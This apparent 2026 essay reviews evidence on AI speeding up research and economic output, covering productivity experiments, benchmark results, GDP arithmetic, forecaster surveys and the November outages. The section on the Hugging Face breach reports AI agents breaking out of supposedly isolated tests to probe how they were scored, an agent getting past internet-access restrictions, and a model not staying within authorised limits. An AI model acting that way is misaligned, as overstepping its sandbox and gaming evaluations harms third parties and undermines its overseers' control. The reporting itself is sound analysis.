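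METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this result more trustworthy than a poll, but the experiment covers one easily measured task and compares two AI models, so it gives no estimate of what people would have done without AI.

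The strongest objection to METR's conclusion, which Rodriguez also reports, comes from Ord. He noted that Anthropic used a much larger training run for Mythos, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that, he estimated that progress in the test scores had accelerated by a factor of only 1.4. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, and Naam cites an analysis by Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change. But Tadepalli, who expected to cast doubt on METR's result, checked it against public data and was convinced.

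Anthropic had committed to stronger security and monitoring once AI made two years of progress possible in one. In August it said the speed-up was still below twofold, but METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic has since said in its IPO filing that it has crossed the threshold.

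A true doubling would not prove the loop sustains itself, because hiring twice as many researchers would also speed up progress for a while, even if r were 0.5. A pace that kept rising while staff and computing power stayed the same would be better evidence, but Anthropic has been adding computing power throughout. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

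### How much outsiders would see

If the loop became self-sustaining, new models should arrive sooner and improve more each time, but only if companies released them. METR's estimate relies partly on three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged trend.

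Prices might be a better sign of whether AI is speeding its own progress. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of five to 13 a year. They conservatively estimate that the underlying computing cost falls fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. If AI were making its own software more efficient, prices should fall faster, and anyone can look them up. But a company short of chips might keep its prices high and use the savings for more research.

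The research itself would barely affect GDP. OpenAI's median researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October 2026. If 2,000 researchers did so for 250 days a year, the bill would be $1.2 billion, or about 0.004% of US GDP. The heaviest tenth of users spent at least $23,000 a day, and even at that rate the bill would be under 0.04%. GDP would rise noticeably only after customers had put the new models to work, and the models at the top of Epoch's index still fall short of its standard for an employee.

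A fast feedback loop in AI progress could therefore run for a year or more while economic growth stayed near 2%. People with access to the companies' internal data would see it first. In Anthropic's case, METR could publish its conclusion but not most of the evidence behind it.

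## What experiments and economic data show so far

Researchers outside the AI companies can publish their evidence on how much AI adds to people's work. Most of it comes from programming, where people adopted AI early and keep detailed records of who changed what and when. The gains look very large when researchers count lines of code and much smaller when they count finished programs. They are probably still too small to see in the economy as a whole.

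### Do programmers finish sooner with AI?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment, which METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 jobs on projects they had contributed to for five years on average, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The jobs took 19% longer with AI, so a job that would have taken an hour without it took about 71 minutes. The programmers believed afterwards that it had taken 48 minutes, and economists had forecast 37 minutes.

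Because the programmers described each job before random assignment, longer code or extra small changes could not be counted as progress. The setting was hard for AI because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers already knew them well. The AI models, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are long out of date, but the finding that programmers badly misjudged their own speed still matters.

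METR began another experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for the ten programmers who had taken part before and by 4% for the 47 newcomers. Neither estimate is precise enough to rule out a small slowdown. METR considers both unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

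Suppose AI cuts the time needed by 10% on 70% of jobs and by 60% on the rest. The average saving is 25%, but if programmers submit only the jobs where AI saves little, the experiment will measure 10%. The 2025 trial may have had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant says he held back jobs that were too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyses the later data and estimates a speed-up of about 20%, but only under assumptions chosen to favour AI.

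Programmers report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day, although the chart adds little to her paper.

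Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. AI very probably saves programmers time now, but these studies cannot show how much.

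### Paid projects from start to finish

Another way to test AI is to give it a whole project and see whether a client would accept the result. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, ranging from architectural plans to animated advertisements. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI systems received the same instructions and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best system met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

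By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had passed 15.8% of projects (38), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%. Part of the improvement may have come from a better set-up, in which a second AI agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project. The limit in the original tests was $30, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

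At a pass rate of 15.8%, each acceptable result from Fable 5 would cost about $950 if the model used its full budget on every attempt, while professionals charged an average of $633. The pass rate therefore doesn't measure how much clients could save. They would save money only if they could tell in advance which projects AI would get right, or if most attempts cost far less than the limit.

They would also have to check the work. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An automated judge, tuned on older models, passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human judges passed.

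Unlike on METR's software tasks, AI did not fail more often on these projects when the work took a person longer. It could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but it finished in minutes some artwork that would have taken a person hours. Forecasters therefore cannot use the trend in time horizons on software tasks to predict when AI will automate design or video work.

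The index covers 23 of the 64 kinds of work on the freelance site Upwork and leaves out projects that require conversation with the client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that even high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. But the index can also understate how useful AI is to a professional, because a draft that she could fix in an hour counts as a failure.

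Newer models have done better on professional tasks with verifiable outcomes. Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each passed between 42% and 46% of the 122 such tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. These tasks differ from freelance projects, so the higher scores do not show that the models would do equally well on freelance work.

### A company that tried to double its output

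A firm can benefit from AI without handing over whole projects to it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests the company accepted. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, each active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

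AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that by April 2026 AI had multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods, designed for cases where people start at different times, gave average gains since starting of only 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. But developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so its effect is hard to separate from that of their enthusiasm.

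Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and doubled only after nine months of use. A survey of AI adoption would have counted their company as an adopter long before then, so adoption figures can rise well before most of the economic effect appears.

Developers who started using AI produced 44% more pull requests in codebases started since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. Electric motors similarly helped new factories more than old mills. The pattern may help explain the slowdown in METR's 2025 trial, where programmers worked on large, mature projects.

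Reviewing the extra code became a problem. The number of pull requests more than tripled, and the load on each reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so the number accepted or rejected without human review rose roughly ninefold. The company relied on AI reviewers instead, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is somewhat reassuring about obvious faults, but code that slowly becomes harder to understand might not cause reversals for years. In a survey of other programmers for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

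This company was close to an ideal case because it paid for as much AI as its developers wanted, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound. Spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, reached $856 per developer a month, which is still little compared with an engineer's salary. The study cannot show whether the extra code was worth anything to customers.

### From more code to more software

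In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the extra code further by studying more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

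| What the developer produced | Output with AI (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of software | 1.3 |

The gain was even smaller when measured by use. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces the economists examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may have trouble finding them, but the data don't show how much each explanation matters.

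Comparing people a year apart avoids a control group in which many people secretly use AI. However, other changes that made developers busier in the later year could be mistaken for effects of AI. The economists checked for such errors by running the same comparison on coding tools without AI. They could not study the software that firms write for their own use, where AI might have saved money without leading to any public releases.

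They attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next, half the value that Korinek and colleagues assumed for the whole economy. As an illustration, if code and later human work have equal weight in the growth models' formula for complementary work, multiplying the code by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If AI also doubled what people could get done at the later stage, the same 2.8-fold increase in code would bring output to 2.3 times its original level.

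By this calculation, AI that only gets better at writing code will add almost nothing more, but AI that can also review, test and release software could add a great deal. The company that wanted to double its output had already begun this change, with AI reviewing about 84% of its pull requests by April 2026. The elasticity reflects how people worked when the economists collected their data, and it could change if firms reorganise.

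AI has had a smaller effect across all programmers than among those who adopt every new tool. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a classifier to find AI-written functions in the work of 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised the total amount of code people contribute online by just 3.6%. If both figures applied to the same code, people would be writing about a quarter less by hand. AI would then mostly be replacing code they would otherwise have written, which may leave them time for other work.

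### How much could reach GDP

Suppose that making software accounts for 3% of GDP. If each additional release were as valuable as the existing ones, a 30% increase in releases would raise GDP by a one-time 0.9%, and a 3.6% increase would raise it by about 0.1%.

A rough calculation for the whole economy gives a similar answer. Korinek and colleagues estimated that people were using AI for 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. If it cut the cost of that work by a third, the total gain would be about 0.5% of output. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, that is 0.13 percentage points of growth a year. Statisticians often revise a single quarter's growth by more than that. So GDP would look much the same even if AI were already very useful to the people who use it.

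Statisticians count data centre construction in GDP as investment when it happens, whether or not anybody uses the computers, and they subtract imported equipment. Suppose American companies spend $300 billion more on data centres this year than last year, and half of the increase goes on imports. The other $150 billion directly adds 0.5 percentage points to growth in a $30 trillion economy. If they spend the same total next year, it adds nothing further, because growth depends on the change in spending. If they go back to the old level, that would subtract about half a point from growth.

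A year of strong growth could therefore come from a construction boom, and a fall in construction could hide real gains from using AI. AI companies' revenue is also an unreliable measure of AI's effect on the economy. When a bank pays an AI company $10 million, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises, but the bank's falls by the same amount unless AI helps it produce more.

Output per hour worked is a better measure of the gains from use, especially in industries that buy AI rather than make it. But it can also rise just because each worker has more equipment, so economists calculate total factor productivity, which measures how much firms produce from a given amount of labour and capital. If this rose for several years in hospitals, law firms and shops, that would be good evidence that AI had begun to make firms outside the technology industry more productive. A few weak years would be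 less informative, because they could be the early dip of the J-curve.

### Jobs and freelance work

American companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the layoff-tracking firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that appears in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month, so these cuts were less than 2% of the six-month total. The count relies on the reasons companies give, so it may include cuts they would have made anyway, and it misses companies that stop hiring instead of cutting jobs.

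Freelance markets should react faster, since clients can change what they buy from week to week. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the fields most exposed to AI. In those fields, freelancers' education, experience and ratings became about 8% less predictive of who got hired, while their hourly rates became more predictive.

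This roughly fits Imas's forecast that the premium on expertise would shrink first. But employers cut back on technology workers when interest rates rose in 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, so AI may not explain the whole fall. The data also end too early to show much effect from the models that raised the best score on the Remote Labor Index from 4.2% to 15.8%.

Some freelancers may be gaining from AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 report written with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, but it is compatible with the fall in demand elsewhere, since clients could be spending less on routine writing and more on people who can set up AI systems.

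It is equally hard to tell whether AI is reducing the number of jobs for young people. Firms that use AI for simple tasks might hire fewer beginners. But the jobs most exposed to AI are mostly desk jobs, many of which people can do from home, and firms might avoid hiring for remote jobs beginners who are hard to train at a distance. Either could produce an employment gap between young people in exposed jobs and everyone else, though a study of all recent graduates might not detect it. Researchers could check whether the gap is just as large in exposed jobs that require people to come to the office. If it is, remote work is unlikely to be the cause.

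### Which forecasts fit the evidence

If the economy absorbs AI gradually, we would expect the nine-month climb in output at the software company, the small gains in old code and the lack of extra demand for new apps. These findings also fit the forecast of a sudden break, if AI adds little until it can do the last stage of work that still needs people.

The findings fit less well with expecting both that AGI is close and that growth will visibly speed up before it arrives. AI has advanced furthest in software, and even there a 17-fold increase in code has raised releases by only 30%. To speed up world growth within a few years, AI would need much larger effects on finished products, in industries far bigger than software.

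Future scores on the Remote Labor Index could help show whether AI progress is gradual or abrupt. The best score rose by about 13 percentage points in eight months. At that rate, it would reach 29% after another eight months and 42% after sixteen. But success rates often follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of success multiply by a constant factor over equal periods. The odds rose 7.3-fold in the first eight months, and repeating that rise twice would take the score to 58% and then 91%. In that case, AI would go from failing at most of these freelance projects to completing most of them in about two years. Both extrapolations are weak, because each uses only two points and the set-up changed between them, but they differ enough for the next few results to favour one over the other.

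Another test is whether software releases catch up with the growth in code. If they do so within months of a new model, AI has probably removed the bottleneck. If the gap lasts through several more generations of models, the obstacle is more likely to be customers, law or the way firms work. The evidence so far favours the slower path. Demirer and colleagues found that with autocomplete alone, commits rose by 36% and releases by 10%. With agents as well, commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%, so each additional commit now leads to fewer additional releases.

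## Disruption seen in events and politics rather than in output

An accident can be obvious to everyone yet barely affect national statistics. On 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for four hours, and airlines cancelled more than 16,000 flights, according to Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel*. If each cancellation cost the economy $50,000, the total would be $800 million, or about 0.01% of a quarter's GDP. AI could therefore cause much visible disruption before it affected output. People can also blame AI for disruption it did not cause, as many did that week.

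### From the Hugging Face breach to a shelved model

AI's role is clearest in the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI agents attacked it between 11 and 13 July, during a supposedly isolated test. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. Even real incidents become visible only when someone detects and discloses them.

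OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Delays hurt a company in a close race, so these decisions are better evidence of concern than a public statement would be. They did not stop progress for long, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

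Governments had noticed by then too. In late September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. Days later, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which can't be enforced in court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed an investigation of the leading AI companies, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the breach can't have prompted it. California has accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing models without safeguards (L.A. Times, *‘It’s not fine’*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, now also chairs a White House "Super Intelligence Force" (WOKV, *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*). Members of Congress have questioned four financial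 regulators about AI-powered attacks (FedScoop, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*).

All this happened while growth looked ordinary, as the events-first forecast predicts.

### What AI had to do with the November failures

The failures of mid-November frightened far more people, but AI's part in them was smaller and less certain.

| Date and system | Cause given by the operator or officials | Link to AI |
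|---|---|---|
| 12 November, Microsoft email | Old bug, heavy traffic and reduced server capacity | None established |
| 13 November, air traffic | Bad installation of a router | None found |
| 16 November, JPMorgan Chase | Software bug, or a security patch | Probably indirect |
| 16 November, United Airlines | Unspecified technology problem | None established |
| 17 November, Apple | Unspecified internal update | None established |
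| 17 November, National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance, or an urgent security patch | Indirect, with the best support |

Bryan Bedford, head of the FAA, told Congress on 1 December that the largest failure began when a technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, forced through the installation of a new router without realising that its fibre-optic line was faulty. The mistake flooded the air traffic network with messages (WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*). The contractor blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Bedford's findings are preliminary, but neither account involves AI, and a router caused a similar but smaller failure in 2009.

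CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that AI had helped uncover two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, and that organisations everywhere then rushed to update their systems. Clayton said the NSA's network had failed to restart properly after such an update. However, The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) cites a report by the security publication The Record that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw.

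The evidence on the banks is less direct. Chase blamed its failure on a software bug, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that a security patch had caused it (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed AI-related patching for recent banking glitches (Betz, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, 2026), but the bank had said that its systems were running normally on the day of the Chase failure (Daitzman, *A Week of Failures Exposes America's Digital Fragility*). A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched patches to the NSA and banking failures (Forlini, *'A failure of implementation'*, 2026).

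Nobody has established that an AI system acting on its own caused any of these failures. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI programs rewriting their own code had overloaded old systems, but he was repeating what an unnamed person in the industry had told him (Hindustan Times, *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages*, 2026).

The indirect route is more plausible. When AI finds flaws faster, attackers can exploit them faster, so companies have to install more fixes with less time to test them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security company Qualys in TechCentral.ie's *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (2026). Suppose one fix in a thousand causes a serious failure. A company that installs 60 in a month has a 6% chance of at least one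 failure, but a company that installs 1,200 has a 70% chance, even if its engineers are just as careful as before.

Patching is also expensive. Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, on top of 3,000 of its own staff. If each person costs $200,000 a year, the total is $800 million a year. The work protects the bank but produces no extra banking services, so it would lower measured productivity slightly. At 0.003% of US GDP, the effect would be too small to notice in the national figures.

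This disruption may not last. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he expects discoveries of flaws to peak and then decline as companies fix their old software. The decline will take longer if AI also writes new code faster than people can check it.

### How unusual was that week?

People online quickly blamed rogue AI agents for the outages. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, gives figures from Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. Americans filed nearly 6 million reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But there had been only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with the usual five.

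A cluster of outages alone is weak evidence of a common cause. Going by Downdetector's figures, if five major outages a month came at random, three or more would fall in the same seven days about one week in nine. That is more often than T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, implied when he told the L.A. Times that so many failures in such a short time were "statistically improbable" as pure coincidence. The calculation doesn't cover systems that the public never sees, such as the NSA's network.

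Some of the coverage also exaggerated AI's role. Tangermann (2026) is headlined *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, but explains that rushed security updates caused the trouble. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* cites reports that bots spread conspiracy theories about AI during the outages. It argues that AI may have prevented something worse, because criminals might otherwise have found the same flaws first. That is possible, but nobody can count prevented attacks, and the Cato Institute opposes heavy regulation of AI.

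Official reassurance also deserves some suspicion. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, pointed out to the L.A. Times that companies were ruling out a cyberattack while saying they did not yet know the cause. They also had reason to fear shareholder lawsuits. He worried that if a tiny human error can bring down an important system, a deliberate attack could do so more easily. An incident can therefore be good evidence that a country is vulnerable to AI even when AI played no part in it.

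### Mathematical proofs and GDP

Mathematicians have more reason than most people to feel that something has changed. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In late November Zvi reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

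A proof that passes Lean's checks is very unlikely to contain a faulty step. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions, but both checks are much easier than reading the whole proof. Formal recognition will take longer, since the Clay Mathematics Institute pays its $1 million prize only if mathematicians still accept a proof two years after publication.

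Zvi also reports that Anthropic proved that VP and VNP are different. The question of whether they differ is an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The result does not settle P versus NP. Zvi says the computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded to the run of results with a string of capitalised expletives.

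Proving the Riemann Hypothesis will barely affect GDP. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true, so few practical applications were waiting for a proof. Even the prize money would not count toward GDP, because statisticians treat a prize as a transfer rather than payment for something produced.

GDP can also leave out most of the value of software that people build for themselves. Zvi describes how Eli Tyre spent 70 hours over two months building programs with a Claude subscription. Claude estimated that the same work would once have taken at least 7,000 hours and cost $500,000. That estimate comes from the product itself and may be far too high. But if Tyre paid $200 a month and sold nothing, GDP would include only the $400 in subscription fees, whatever the programs were worth to him.

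Shopping by AI agents is easier to count, and Zvi reports that it grew 80-fold in three months. That is a doubling every two weeks. He adds that it started from such a small base that it does not yet affect the economy.

### What the public has noticed

Between 2022 and 2025, Americans became much more familiar with AI but not steadily more worried about it. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. The share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in early 2025, and the share of workers who had used it for their jobs rose from 8% to 28%. The share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, then was 50% in 2025. In an October 2024 survey, 32% of workers expected AI to reduce their own job opportunities in the long run. These surveys came before the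 breaches and the arguments about AGI in 2026, so they provide a baseline but don't measure the public's reaction to those events.

People's behaviour in November gives some evidence of disruption. Some people withdrew cash, and others in the United States and Britain bought generators and emergency supplies, according to a Guardian report summarised in *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026). Republican members of Congress asked the administration for briefings, and the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, wanted intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation. Bessent blamed a fall in the stock market partly on investors' fear that Democrats would slow the construction of AI infrastructure, though as a member of a Republican administration he had an obvious reason to blame Democrats.

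All of this may be a poor guide to how people would react to AGI. *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, argues that people who dismiss the danger are mostly picturing today's chatbots or assuming that AGI is far away, and that they might react very differently to a system that had its own goals and kept working when nobody was talking to it. The essay compares this to COVID, when a few very worried people alarmed their friends and average attitudes changed within weeks. If 1% of people were alarmed and the number doubled every five days, 32% would be alarmed after 25 days, though a poll taken at the start would have given almost no warning of the change.

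The essay's description of language models as having no lasting goals and no ability to act in the world is out of date. Agents now work for hours and have broken into Hugging Face. If seeing AI act independently were enough to change most people's minds, that breach should have begun to do so. The most visible panic came four months later, over failures that ordinary people experienced themselves and that AI had mostly not caused. This supports the claim that alarm can spread quickly, but suggests that it may not follow the evidence. One reply to the essay predicted that the issue would split people along party lines. The essayist shared that concern, because public belief in climate change fell at one point even as the evidence grew.

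### Which transformation comes first

*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, sketches three possible paths that differ in what AI changes first. A "silent intelligence explosion" is the familiar forecast of calm followed by a sudden break, caused by AI that rapidly improves itself. In a "turbocharged economy", AI speeds up many industries first, and society has time to learn how to manage capable agents, though it may have to cope with mass redundancies. On the third path, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, which could either mislead them or help them see later dangers coming.

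The order determines how much warning people get and what they can do with it. On the silent path, today's institutions will have to respond, so Forethought would give priority to automating safety research and preparing for a coordinated slowdown. On the economic path, governments would already have seen years of obvious change, but different groups might be in power. Forethought says people can influence the order by speeding up some uses of AI and slowing others. It also thinks today's researchers are better placed to work on the early changes, because nobody else will get the chance and later researchers will have better AI to help them.

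Forethought doubts that the silent path deserves as much attention as it gets. Like Christiano, it expects systems short of AGI to cause considerable change first, and it thinks today's systems already seem close to doing so. The private speedup in Anthropic's research is a reason to take the silent path more seriously than Forethought did in 2025. But AI has visibly disrupted institutions in 2026, most of all in security, through breaches by AI agents and a flood of urgent repairs. This disruption does not fit neatly into any of the three paths.

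If security problems keep coming before economic change, governments will get an ambiguous warning. Most of November's official response concerned routers, patches and whether a foreign state was responsible. A country could solve all those problems and still be unprepared for AI that automates its own research. The agents' breach of Hugging Face was more relevant to that danger, although it didn't strand passengers or empty cash machines.

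## What surveys, forecasters, bets and market prices imply

Economists mostly expect AI to become far more capable by 2030 and expect growth to change very little. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. Respondents took eight hours on average. They divided 100% among three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

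- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and research that used to take years takes months or days.

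An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, but it counted whether or not anybody was using it. On average, economists put the probability of slow progress at 39%, moderate progress at 47% and rapid progress at 14%. Superforecasters put the probability of rapid progress at 13%, and the public put it at 18%.

| Median forecast for the United States | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
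|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth per year, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults in the labour force, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The rapid scenario would meet many definitions of AGI. Yet the median economist expected it to add only one percentage point to growth in the late 2040s, which would leave growth below its 1951–1973 average of about 4%. The economists were unsure, with a typical 80% interval of 1% to 7%, compared with 2.3% to 9.3% for AI specialists.

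Economists most often cited the long delays before earlier technologies raised productivity to explain their forecasts. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Some pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey.

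Economists expect larger changes in work. The labour force, meaning everybody who has a job or is looking for one, included 62.6% of American adults in early 2025. In the rapid scenario, they expect that share to fall to 55% by 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million of the missing workers to AI. They also expect manual and industrial jobs to shrink to 8% of the labour force, while office jobs stay at about 20%. In the Anthropic Institute's model, by contrast, office workers lose jobs and everybody else gains them, but the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

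Only about 3% of the experts the researchers approached completed the survey. Just two of the 69 economists, whom the Forecasting Research Institute describes as "leading", came from the group the researchers recruited for being well known. The survey closed in February 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, the release of Astra and METR's finding that Anthropic's research had roughly doubled in speed. Respondents might give rapid progress a higher probability today.

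### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

Tom Cunningham has argued that forecasters mostly agree about economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by statistically separating the two kinds of disagreement. They found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because the experts expected different effects from equally capable AI.

The middle half of economists gave rapid progress a 7% to 20% chance. For example, if two economists at the ends of that range both think it would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. If two others both give it a 14% chance, but one thinks it would add nothing and the other thinks it would add six points, their forecasts differ by 0.84 points.

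This is good evidence against Cunningham's claim, but the survey could not fully separate the two questions. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for the late 2040s. Two people who imagine the same AI in 2030 may imagine very different AI fifteen years later, and the researchers would count that as a disagreement about economics. "Most" tasks is also imprecise, and growth models give very different results depending on whether people still have to do 10% of the work or none of it.

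### What the public's answers add up to

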